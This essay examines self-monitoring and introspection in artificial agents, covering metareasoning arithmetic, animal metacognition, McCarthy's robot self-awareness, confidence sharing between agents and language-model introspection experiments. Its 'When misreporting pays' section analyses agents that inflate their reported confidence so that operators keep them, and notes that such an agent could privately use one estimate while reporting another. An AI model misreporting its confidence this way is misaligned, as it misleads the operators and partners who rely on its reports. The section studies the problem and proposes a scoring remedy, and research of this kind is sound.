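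The theorem is also about a model of the system under control, not of the regulator. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment, and one of their examples shows an animal using information about the outside world to control an internal state. A cow's brain has a centre that triggers more heat production if its blood cools. Yet when ice-cold air passes over the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its nervous system detects the cold at the skin and responds before the blood has cooled. They consider this the better method, since a regulator that waits for an error cannot prevent every error.

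Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a different theorem that covers regulation of both the environment and the self. They describe an agent and an environment that affect each other through actions and sensor readings. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. For each agent state, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this subset, and treat the list as what the agent then believes about its environment. They proved that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, although the agent may forget some of what it could have inferred.

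Suppose a room stays between 19 and 22 degrees whenever its thermostat is on and between 22 and 25 whenever it is off. An observer can then interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. This belief is about the thermostat's environment, and the same would be true of an organism regulating its own body temperature. Even very simple systems can be interpreted as having such beliefs. Virgo and colleagues point out that a doorstop satisfies their theorem. It has only one state, so the observer attributes to it a single belief that never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs about a case depend on the clues she finds.

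We can also apply this theorem within a single robot, because Virgo and colleagues let the observer decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. We could treat the delivery robot's planner as the environment, and the component that monitors it as the agent. If the component regulates the planner well, an observer can attribute beliefs about the planner to it. But these beliefs may be as trivial as the doorstop's, because a component that orders a check of every plan needs only one state. We therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether self-regulation requires a representation that changes with the system's own states. That depends on what the agent would gain from such a representation.

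### When is a check worth its cost?

An agent that can think longer about a problem has to decide when to do so. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, and a small example shows what information the decision requires.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. It can check an answer before giving it, but it loses 1 point for each check. Half of the tasks are hard and half are easy. A check raises the agent's chance of being right from 0.70 to 0.85 on hard tasks and from 0.90 to 0.95 on easy ones.

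| Policy | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Always check | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Check only when confidence is low | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.25 |

Checking gains half a point on a hard task and loses half a point on an easy one, so checking everything gains nothing overall. The agent does better only if it checks more of the hard tasks than the easy ones, as it does in the last row, where its confidence is low on every hard task and high on every easy one.

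Real confidence estimates are less accurate. If the agent checks a fraction *a* of the hard tasks and a fraction *b* of the easy ones, its average score is

8 + 0.25(*a* − *b*).

An agent that checks at random has the same value for *a* and *b*, so it scores 8.0 however often it checks. A confidence estimate that flagged 69 per cent of the hard tasks and 31 per cent of the easy ones, the same rates as the observer's in the signal detection example, would raise the score to about 8.1, a little over a third of the possible gain.

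If producing the estimate loses the agent more than 0.25 points per task, even a perfect estimate is not worth having. The estimate is also useless if all the tasks are hard, because the agent should then check every answer. Self-monitoring is worthwhile only when the agent's reliability varies, the agent can act on the estimate, and producing the estimate loses fewer points than using it gains.

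The agent needs to know how much a check would help, and low confidence is only a proxy for that. Suppose the agent has a 0.50 chance of being right on some very obscure questions, and a check raises this to 0.52. Its confidence should be very low, but a check would add only 0.2 points on average, less than the 1 point deducted for making it. An agent that could tell which answers it could improve would outperform one that only measured its confidence. This is one way the demands of control could shape which of its own states an agent can introspect on.

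### The objection from first-order cues

The agent in the example has to separate hard tasks from easy ones, but it may not need to represent its own states to do so. If all the hard tasks are long and all the easy ones are short, it can score 8.25 by following the rule "check the answer to any long task", which depends only on the task's length, a fact about the world.

Researchers who study animals have faced this problem for decades. Kammerer and Frankish describe experiments that tested whether animals can represent features of their own minds, such as how confident they are or whether they know something. Apes, rhesus monkeys, dolphins, rats, cats or pigeons could bet on a response or decline to bet, with payoffs that made it better to decline when uncertain. Some researchers, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, have argued that purely first-order explanations can account for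 the animals' behaviour. Suppose a monkey has to classify patterns of dots as dense or sparse, and declines to bet on patterns of middling density. It might be responding to its own uncertainty, or it might just have learned that middling patterns rarely lead to food.

We can separate these explanations by keeping the task the same and varying the agent. Suppose two delivery robots have parcels for the same address, but one has a recent map and the other has an old one. A rule based on the address treats them alike, although only the one with the old map has reason to take another camera reading. In the numerical example, suppose hard and easy tasks look identical, and the hard ones are those for which this agent has lost a stored fact. Then no rule based on the task's appearance can score more than 8.0, but a rule that uses a signal detecting the missing fact can still score 8.25. Agents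 whose knowledge changes are often in this position, because a task that was hard for them yesterday may be easy today.

A subtler version of the objection is that a weakly held belief might influence behaviour less simply because it is weak. A monkey might decline a bet because its faint impression that the pattern is dense is outweighed by its desire to avoid a penalty, even though nothing in the monkey represents how faint the impression is. Its behaviour would then depend on an internal state, and no external cue would fully predict it, but the monkey would not be introspecting.

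The working definition of introspection requires a representation of the state, not just an internal difference that affects behaviour. One reasonable test is whether the system contains a signal that carries information about the state and could be wrong about it. An engineer could raise the delivery robot's confidence estimate by hand while leaving its plan and map unchanged. If the robot then stops taking extra camera readings, the estimate controls that behaviour and now misrepresents the robot's plan. If there is no separate signal and the plan's own properties trigger the readings directly, the first-order explanation is better. The boundary will not always be sharp, because a network can compute its confidence and its answer in the same layers.

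Such tests are difficult with animals because they cannot describe their states or follow explicit instructions. Kammerer and Frankish note that, in most cases, it is a serious possibility that animals' responses are not sensitive to introspection. They add that the debate has focused more on whether animals have metacognition than on what kind of architecture could support it. With a machine that engineers have designed, an investigation can start from the architecture.

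### Monitoring by design

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) recommend evaluating an artificial system by working out what it needs in order to do its job, rather than by how closely it resembles a human. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took a similar approach to robot self-awareness in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). He described a program as conscious of itself when it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes, and looked for the facts a robot would need to carry out tasks for people in the everyday world.

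One of McCarthy's central cases is a robot that has to realise it does not know something. It will often have to conclude that the information in its memory cannot settle a question, and that it should stop reasoning and look elsewhere. This is hard for the kind of robot McCarthy had in mind, which stores everything it knows as sentences in a logical language. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, explains why with the example of a telephone number.

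If the robot knows the number, it can show that it does by deducing the number. To show that it doesn't know the number, it would have to prove that no number follows from its stored sentences. But every sentence follows from an inconsistent set of sentences, so this proof would also show that the robot's knowledge is consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy's solution is to let the robot prove something weaker, namely that if its knowledge is consistent, the number does not follow from it.

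The same review sketches an architecture in which the robot has a main memory and a smaller part of memory that McCarthy calls its consciousness. The robot can reason only with sentences in this smaller part, and its conclusions go back there, crowding out older sentences. Some sentences about the surroundings appear there automatically, such as one recording who has just come into the room. Other sentences result from mental actions, which include retrieving a sentence from main memory and observing the robot's own state.

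McCarthy lists the self-observations such a robot would need. It should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so it can refer to its past beliefs. It should observe its intentions, because intending to do one thing makes some other possibilities irrelevant. It should also record how it arrived at its beliefs. Most of its important beliefs will be uncertain conclusions that new evidence could overturn, and a record of their origins would help it decide what to revise. A robot with such records could even explain why it does *not* believe something.

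McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, thought self-awareness was unlikely to be feasible or useful in a program that just computes an answer, and more promising in one that carries on an activity over time. He imagined a reasoning program that gives problems to a separate theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. The reasoning program monitors the prover's intermediate results. If too many are redundant, it restarts the prover with different initial conditions and forbids sentences of a certain form. McCarthy wanted SNARK, an existing theorem prover, to detect that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. Like the checking in the numerical example, this monitoring is useful because it directs effort to the cases where a change of method would help.

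In another of his examples, a machine might know that it will notice whenever its battery is low, so it can treat the absence of a warning as evidence that it has enough power. If a sensor breaks, the machine should instead know that it might not notice a low battery, so it can no longer rely on the absence of a warning. Knowing whether it would notice a low charge is closer to introspection than measuring the charge is, because it concerns the machine's own capacity for awareness.

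McCarthy expected useful machine self-awareness to differ from the human kind. He regarded many aspects of human self-awareness as bugs that nobody would want in a computer, and noted that designers can make every component of a machine's state readable by its program. Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020) stayed closer to the human model in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, drawing on the silent self-talk that accompanies introspection in people and helps them regulate themselves.

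Bryson (2009) argued against the idea that consciousness is a special kind of self-knowledge by pointing out that complete access to a machine's states is already common. Debugging software can show which instruction a program is executing and what values are in its memory, yet nobody calls such software conscious. It doesn't introspect under the working definition either if the information goes only to a human programmer. To introspect, a program must be able to use the information to control what it is doing, which requires a manageable selection of facts. McCarthy suggested selecting states that the program can observe, that last long enough to matter, and that form a system with its other states, as beliefs do when they lead to further beliefs and then to action.

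Some cognitive architectures already track their free resources and their knowledge of a task (Kammerer and Frankish cite a 2020 survey by Kotseruba and Tsotsos). The numerical example requires both kinds of information, because free resources determine how much of a burden a check is, and knowledge of the task determines how much the check could help.

### Counting tokens

Agents built from language models can monitor themselves similarly, but part of the monitoring may happen outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, a program that assembles the model's input, calls external tools, keeps track of the agent's state and runs the model repeatedly until the task is complete. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and its operator may also limit how many it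 can use on a task. A harness can count the tokens used so far and add the number remaining to the model's input.

This count can change what the agent should do. Early in a job, a check might lower the agent's score by 1 point, as before. When the budget has almost run out, the same check might prevent the agent from finishing another part of the job, and so lower the score by 2 points. Checking a hard task would then yield 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 points, compared with 7.0 for not checking. The agent should therefore skip checks it would have made earlier, even though it is no more confident in its answer.

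A token count is a useful example of self-monitoring, but it is poor evidence of introspection. Like a battery reading, it measures a resource and carries no information about what the agent believes or intends. It also reaches the model as text, so whether the agent is measuring itself depends on whether we count the harness as part of the agent. If the agent is the model alone, it is reading an external instrument, like a person looking at a clock during an exam. McCarthy anticipated this problem when he wrote that the boundary between self and non-self is fairly clear for humans, who have skin, but may be somewhat arbitrary for computer systems.

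A harness could also supply information about the agent's cognition. It might run the model several times on the same question, measure how much the answers differ, and report the disagreement to the model before the model commits to an answer. That measurement would describe how the system is currently handling the question and could control what it does next, so it would come much closer to the working definition. But the designer would have chosen what to measure, when to measure it and how to describe it.

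### Could agents add monitoring themselves?

Kammerer and Frankish raise the possibility that artificial agents could develop forms of introspection very different from ours if their self-monitoring evolves through their own self-improvement. However, people designed the monitoring in the existing artificial systems they cite. The numerical example helps show when self-improvement would and would not lead to monitoring.

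Suppose that an agent can rewrite its own software. It proposes a change, tries the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. At first it never checks its answers, and its average score is 8.0. If it adds a confidence estimate but doesn't use it, the score stays the same or falls slightly because of the extra computation. If it instead checks every answer, the score also stays at 8.0. The score rises to 8.25 only if the agent makes both changes and uses the estimate to choose which answers to check. An agent that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore never reach 8.25. One that also keeps neutral changes could start by checking every answer and later learn to check selectively. But if each check deducts 1.1 points instead of 1, checking every answer lowers the score to 7.9, so this agent would reject that change too, even though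 selective checking would still score 8.2.

Even if the agent makes both changes at once, it may not notice the benefit. Scores vary widely between tasks because each answer earns either 10 points or nothing, minus any points deducted for checking. If the agent tests the old and new versions on separate random sets of tasks, each set must contain roughly 1,750 tasks for the expected gain to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Using the same tasks for both versions could reduce this number.

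The agent could also improve without monitoring itself. Raising its unchecked success rate on hard tasks from 0.70 to 0.75 would increase the average to 8.25. For self-improvement, monitoring is therefore worthwhile only where it helps more than the same effort spent on the first-order skill. This is most likely when errors are hard to eliminate, depend on the agent's changing condition, and can still be corrected if the agent detects them in time. An agent could also have reason to monitor itself if others might attack it or if its partners need to know how confident it is.

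Such pressures, where they exist, would not favour human categories in particular. Kammerer and Frankish suggest that useful introspection would pick out patterns in a system's states that are easy to detect, easy to modify and highly predictive. A self-modifying agent might find such a pattern in disagreement between two of its subsystems, or in a combination of internal values that people have no word for. It would not need to classify the pattern as doubt, as long as responding to it improved its results.

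To show that an agent had added monitoring unprompted, researchers would have to trace where the addition came from. The agent's original software might already contain a confidence check, or its instructions might suggest one. If a language model proposes the changes, it was probably trained on much human advice about checking one's work, and it might add a function called "confidence" for the same reason a human programmer would. The agent would then have added the monitoring without being told to, but the idea would still have come from humans.

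Researchers would also have to examine what the new component tracks. A log of past scores records performance, and a counter records resources, but neither represents a current belief or plan. A component that estimates the reliability of the answer the agent is considering is more likely to represent the agent's own state, unless it relies only on features of the task, such as its length. Researchers could test this by keeping the task the same, altering the agent's stored knowledge, and checking whether the estimates change. They could then swap estimates between tasks and measure the effect on the agent's score. If the score did not change, the agent would not be using the estimates to regulate itself.

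## What changes when agents share their internal states?

An agent that uses a confidence estimate only to regulate itself can store the estimate in any form its own software can read. For example, two delivery robots might each slow down when confidence in the current plan drops below a threshold. Robot A stores its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, while Robot B adds up forty internal values and slows down when the total drops below −12. Both designs work, and an engineer could double all of B's values and its threshold without changing B's behavior.

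The format matters once the robots have to agree on a route. If A's confidence is 0.7 and B's total is −9, neither robot can interpret the other's number. B has to compress its forty values into a message short enough to send. The robots need a common scale, so that the same number from either of them means the same chance of being right. They also need a code that marks whether a number is about the route or about B's position on the map. Kammerer and Frankish expect artificial agents that communicate about their internal states to repackage the information in a format that is easy to transmit and interpret, and to need more complex introspective devices to do so.

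Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, argue that people have separate systems for private and shared metacognition. The private system, which they call system 1 metacognition, works automatically and often unconsciously. For example, the average firing rate of a group of neurons might represent the length of a line, and how much their firing rates vary then carries information about how reliable that representation is. Shea and colleagues count this as metacognition if the brain uses the information to adjust how much influence the perception has. Other processes in the same brain can learn to use the signal, whatever its format, but nobody else's brain has access to it.

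In System 2 metacognition, which is explicit, a person selects or infers information about her own cognition, puts it into a form she can report, and works out what to do about it. Shea and colleagues propose that its distinctive role is to coordinate people who are working together. A hunter can tell his companion how well he has located a rabbit, and the two can then decide whose aim to rely on. The explicit system has limited capacity, and some evidence suggests that people under mental load stop using several cues and rely on one summary of them. The summary is easier to communicate but omits some of the information in the cues.

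### What a single number leaves out

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, worked out how much a pair loses by sharing only a summary. In their model, two observers must decide together which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Each observer gets a noisy reading, *x*, which is positive if the second display seemed to contain the target and negative if the first did. The noise has standard deviation σ, and the observer's sensitivity, *s*, is 1/σ in suitable units.

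The pair's sensitivity depends on what the observers tell each other. The last two columns of the table show the results of the formulas for two pairs.

| What the observers share | Sensitivity of the pair | *s*₁ = 1, *s*₂ = 2 | *s*₁ = 0.5, *s*₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Choices only, following whoever has the better record | the larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
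| Confidence | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| The reading and its reliability | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 2.24 | 2.06 |

Confidence in this model is the ratio *x*/σ, so it is high when the reading is large or the noise is small. The pair adds the two confidences and decides by the sign of the total. If the true difference between the displays is *c*, the total is *c*(*s*₁ + *s*₂) on average. Each confidence has a noise of 1, so the total has a noise of √2, and dividing by this gives the formula in the third row. Observers who share *x* and σ separately can weight each reading by 1/σ². The weighted total is *c*(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) on average and has a noise of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which gives the formula in the last row.

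Sharing confidence makes the first pair better than its better member, but it makes the second pair worse, because a receiver cannot tell whether a partner is confident because its reading is large or because its noise is low. Suppose robot A estimates that the river route will save 3 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2, and robot B estimates that it will add 0.6 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each estimate by its standard deviation gives confidences of +1.5 and −1.2, which add up to +0.3, so they take the river route. But B's estimate is precise enough to make a saving near 3 minutes very unlikely, so most of A's figure must be error. The correct weighting divides each estimate by its variance, which gives 0.75 − 2.4 = −1.65, in favour of the other route. If all time differences were equally likely beforehand, B has a 79 per cent chance of being right.

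Sharing confidence helps only if the weaker observer's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of the stronger one's, whereas sharing the full signal never hurts. The two methods become equivalent if the receiver already knows how sensitive each sender is. Multiplying a confidence of *x*/σ by the sender's sensitivity, *s*, gives *x*/σ², the same weighted reading the full signal would provide. Agents that keep accurate records of each other's reliability therefore need to share only one number per decision.

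### Experiments with human pairs

Bahrami and colleagues tested the model on pairs of people. The participants saw two displays of six striped patches, each for 85 milliseconds. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each participant separately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and then they learned the right answer.

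In the first experiment, the two members of each of the 15 pairs had similar sensitivity, and the pairs did better than their better members. In the second, the experimenters secretly added visual noise to one person's display, both or neither, chosen at random on each trial. Pairs kept their advantage when both members had the same amount of noise and lost it when only one did. When one person's sensitivity was below 40 per cent of the other's, the pair usually did worse than the better member. The results fitted the confidence formula and were significantly below what the full-signal formula predicted.

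Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better members, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. When pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, they still outperformed their better members. People can evidently convey useful information about their own reliability without an outside check. Bahrami and colleagues could not rule out that participants conveyed both the reading and its reliability but combined them badly.

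A later study by the same group suggests that people do combine such information badly. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, gave the noisy display to the same member of each pair throughout, so the pair could have learned whom to trust. Pairs who talked still did worse than their better members. Pairs who couldn't talk, but showed their choices and confidence by each moving a marker up to five steps along a line, did no worse than their better members. One explanation is that people in conversation treat each other as equally reliable, perhaps out of politeness, even when the evidence is against it. But talking worked better than the marker when both people had clear displays, and making pairs use the marker as well as talk reduced their gains.

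Machines need not have this bias. Two robots could send each other an estimate and its standard deviation, one more number than people seemed to use. This would help mostly by preventing a less sensitive partner from lowering accuracy. On a task where an agent with a sensitivity of 2 is right 84 per cent of the time, sharing only confidence with a partner whose sensitivity is 0.5 would lower this to 81 per cent, while sharing both numbers would raise it to 85 per cent. If the partners were equally sensitive, sharing both numbers would be no more accurate than sharing confidence alone.

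Larger groups have more to gain from sharing full signals instead of only confidences. Migdał, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011) extended the analysis from pairs to groups of any size. If *n* agents add up their confidences as the pairs did, their joint sensitivity is the sum of their sensitivities divided by √*n*. An agent with a sensitivity of 2 and three partners with sensitivities of 0.5 each would reach a joint sensitivity of only 1.75, compared with 2.18 if all four shared their full signals.

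Real plans involve more than one reading, so a full signal could be much larger. Agents might exchange activations directly, a form of latent communication, but a receiver with different weights would still need a way to interpret them.

### Did communication shape human introspection?

The experiments with pairs support the modest claim that explicit metacognition helps people coordinate. Shea and colleagues distinguish this from the bolder claim that it evolved for this purpose, and that people came to use it to control their own behaviour only later, as a side effect. Chris Frith, a psychologist who worked on both the pair experiments and this bolder proposal, is one of its defenders. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* also uses the pair experiments to describe a social function for explicit introspection.

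The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a related view. According to Vicente and Jorba (2018), in *How Far Does the User-Illusion Go?*, he thinks people can represent their own reasons largely because they have internalised conversation as inner speech. A person who has learned to answer "Why did you do that?" can then ask herself the same question. According to a review on the blog SkepDoc, Dennett cites the ethologist David McFarland, who claimed that communication is the only behaviour that requires an organism to monitor its own control system. Part of McFarland's reasoning was that an animal that monitors itself can avoid revealing too much to its rivals.

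McFarland's claim is too strong, because agents can also benefit from self-monitoring when they have no audience. For example, an agent can use it to decide when to check its own answers. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) also found that the more ways a robot could move, the more it gained from a predictive model of its own dynamics, compared with learning its task directly. These self-models represented the robot's body rather than mental states, but the robot used them to plan without communicating anything to anyone.

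The main reason to doubt the bold claim is that animals without language seem to have metacognition, since some decline to bet on difficult decisions. In some experiments, the activity of single neurons matched this caution more closely than the stimuli did, so the caution is harder to explain as a response to external cues. Shea and colleagues accept this evidence but attribute it to private metacognition, which simple learning from rewards could produce. Their hypothesis predicts that animals lack explicit metacognition.

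They propose a test in which researchers first train an animal to bet on its decisions, then reverse the payoffs so that betting succeeds after decisions that are probably wrong and fails after those that are probably right. An animal that had only learned to seek a reward whenever a certain internal signal was high should struggle with the reversal. An animal that could learn a new meaning for its own confidence would count against the hypothesis.

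Distinguishing the two systems makes the bold claim easier to defend, but also narrows it. Communication might explain why people can report and discuss their confidence, but not why they have a sense of confidence at all. *Knowing Ourselves Together* lists private uses even for explicit metacognition, such as recognising one's own errors and noticing lapses of attention. The fact that explicit metacognition now helps groups therefore does not show that it evolved to do so.

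The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory proposes that the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it to control attention and to understand what other people are attending to. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana et al., 2024), which Graziano co-wrote, suggests that self-models may have evolved in individual animals first and made complex cooperation possible later. Shea and colleagues propose the reverse order for explicit metacognition. Both could be right if private self-models came first, followed by cooperation and then by self-models that could be reported to others.

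### Networks that learn to predict themselves

If self-models make cooperation easier, they should change an agent in ways that help others. Premakumar and colleagues looked for such a change in artificial neural networks. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, to sort small colour pictures into ten categories, and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Some of the networks also had to predict the activations in one or more of their own layers. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

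total error = *w*₁ × classification error + *w*₂ × self-prediction error

A network can lower its self-prediction error by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect to make the networks simpler. They measured the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrow spread means that many weights are near zero and have little effect. They also measured the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. Self-prediction reduced both measures for all three tasks, and increasing *w*₂ generally reduced the threshold further.

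Accuracy changed little in most networks. It rose slightly for film reviews, but small digit-reading networks with a large *w*₂ failed to learn their main task, presumably because self-prediction interfered with it. Premakumar and colleagues inferred that self-predicting networks should also be easier for other agents to predict, but did not test this.

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) describes networks that used attention as transformers do, by computing scores for how strongly each part of an image should influence the processing of the other parts. Some of the networks also had an attention schema, meaning they had learned to predict their own final attention scores while sorting images into two categories.

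Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, and shuffled half of the records. They then trained part of another network, the receiver, to tell the real records from the shuffled ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with a schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without one** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

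Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, and giving the receiver one raised it by about 6. Learning to predict itself seemed to make a network much easier to read but only slightly better at reading others. Networks with and without schemas sorted images equally well, even when they switched to new categories, so the schema did not simply improve learning in general.

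The sender's effect may have another explanation. The networks with schemas also had a component that switched off some of their attention scores, which made the pattern passed to the receivers sparser. Shuffling may be easier to detect in a sparse pattern, whether or not the sender has learned to predict that pattern. Testing a network with the switching component but no self-prediction would show how much each contributed.

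In another experiment, two networks coloured in the same image over several turns. They shared a reward that rose with the number of newly coloured pixels and fell when both chose the same ones. Neither network received the other's choice before making its own. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had schemas, 1.91 for mixed pairs, and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels during training, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues think that the network without a schema had learned to predict its partner. It may also have learned that a partner that colours few pixels leaves more for it to colour.

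These networks did not send each other any reports. The receivers had access to recorded attention scores, and the colouring networks saw only earlier moves. The results therefore suggest that self-modelling can make an agent easier to predict even when it communicates nothing about itself. They do not show whether self-modelling also makes an agent better at describing itself.

### Confidence between language models

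Language-model agents can exchange confidence in words such as "fairly sure" or as percentages, and a harness can combine their answers without discussion. If two agents disagree, adding their signed confidences gives the same answer as following the more confident one. *Does interaction matter?* describes earlier work which found that this rule can outperform the better member of a human pair, even if the two people never interact. But the rule depends on conditions that language models may not meet.

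One condition for sharing confidence usefully is a common scale. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* points out that the same expression of confidence can mean very different things from different people. People seem to adjust to each other. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Fusaroli and colleagues found that pairs of people came to express confidence in more similar language over time, and that pairs whose language aligned more gained more in accuracy. Two language models with fixed weights could adjust to each other only through the text they read. A harness could instead keep a record of each model's accuracy. If a model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it labels "90 per cent sure", the harness can pass that label on as "70 per cent sure".

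Another condition is that the agents make different mistakes. The formulas above assume that the two observers' noise is independent. If the noise has a correlation of ρ, two agents with the same sensitivity *s* reach a joint sensitivity of

*s* × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

Two agents that pool their confidence gain 41 per cent if their noise is independent, but only 5 per cent if it has a correlation of 0.8, and nothing if the correlation is 1. Agents that run the same model, or models trained on much the same text, may often be wrong about the same questions, and may also be confident in the same wrong answers. Pooling confidence then makes matters worse. Studies by Koriat found that human pairs keep relying on confidence when it is misleading, and so do worse than one person alone. Agents that also shared their reasons could detect some of these cases. For instance, two robots could discover that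 they had both used the same outdated map.

For sharing to help, confidence must also depend on something specific to each agent or its answer. If two language models estimated their confidence only from how hard a question looked, they would report the same confidence even when they disagreed, which would not help them decide who was right. So if a pair does benefit from sharing confidence, the models must be sharing more than the question's difficulty, but that extra information might come from each model's past record rather than its current state.

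### When misreporting pays

In the experiments with pairs, both members benefited from reaching the right answer. But an agent may benefit from having its own answer adopted, which would give it a reason to exaggerate. This could happen if its operator keeps the agents whose advice is followed most often.

The confidence model shows what this costs. Suppose an agent with a sensitivity of 1 multiplies every confidence it reports by *k*, while its partner, with a sensitivity of 2, reports honestly. The sensitivity of the pair is then

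(*k* + 2)/√(*k*² + 1).

Honest reporting (*k* = 1) gives 2.12. If the weaker agent doubles its confidence, this drops to 1.79, and exaggerating by more than a third makes the pair worse than the stronger agent alone. Halving its confidence would raise the figure to 2.24, the same as sharing the full signal. So when the stronger agent treats them as equals, the pair does slightly better if the weaker agent understates its confidence than if it reports honestly. If both agents double their confidence, their joint decisions stay the same, but anyone else who takes the numbers literally will be misled.

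An agent that exaggerates in its reports may still need an accurate private estimate to decide when to check its own work. It would then use one value to control its behavior and report another, so its self-reports would be a poor guide to its self-monitoring. Legibility can also become a disadvantage in a contest, where the attention schemas that helped networks share a reward might help an opponent predict them.

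One remedy is to reward accurate reports. Suppose an operator scores each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then deducts 100 points times the squared difference between that score and the agent's stated probability of being right. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of being right expects to lose 21 points if it says 70 per cent and 25 points if it says 90 per cent. Its expected loss is smallest when it reports its true chance of being right. If the deduction were instead proportional to the absolute difference, the agent would do best to claim it was certain to be right.

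The squared fine works only if the operator eventually learns the right answer and if persuading others is worth less to the agent than the extra fine, which is 4 points in this example. It also rewards accuracy from any source, so an agent could minimise its fines by predicting its success from its record on similar questions, without representing its current state.

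## Do language models introspect, and how?

An agent that is penalized for inaccurate confidence can avoid the penalties by consulting its past record, so its reports can be accurate without being introspective. A language model can also produce convincing self-reports by writing what a person would have written. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe asking Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an explanation of how it wrote the poem. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing.

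Some of the other steps could correspond loosely to events in the network. For example, the rhymes in the opening lines did influence the later ones, because the model processes its earlier text before producing each new token. Comșa and Shanahan still reject the account as introspection, because the model most likely imitated human descriptions of writing in its training text. Denials of inner life are no better as evidence, because fine-tuning can teach a model to deny having thoughts whatever its activations are like.

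Researchers test for introspection in two ways. One is to look for privileged access by comparing a model's reports about itself with what an outside observer can work out from the same text. The other is to change the model's activations without changing the text, and check whether its reports change too.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan also tried a self-report that no human author could have supplied, one about the model's temperature. This setting determines how often the program that picks the model's next token chooses improbable ones. The network gives each possible token *i* a score, *z*ᵢ, and the program picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. With just two tokens, scored 2 and 0, the program would pick the first 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but 79 per cent at 1.5.

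Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether the model's temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged the setting to be low. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and judged the setting to be high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection under a "lightweight" definition, which requires an accurate description of an internal state and a causal process that leads from the state to the description. In this case, the temperature affects the text, and the model infers the temperature from the text.

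Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a patient would then be introspecting if she learned of her fever from a thermometer that someone had used on her while she slept. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. To see whether models meet this standard, they asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write factual, neutral or crazy sentences at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever it really was. They were no better at judging the temperature used for their own sentences than for another model's, and no better than chance at either.

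Temperature is hard for a model to introspect on because it takes effect only after the network has computed the scores, so the activations don't reflect it until the chosen tokens come back as input. A model could still judge its temperature better than an outsider could by comparing those tokens with the probabilities it had given them, but the four models apparently did not do this. Their failure is weak evidence about whether models can introspect on states that their activations do reflect.

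### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues reported an early positive result in *Looking Inward* (2025). They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggested that it had information about itself that the examples did not contain. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

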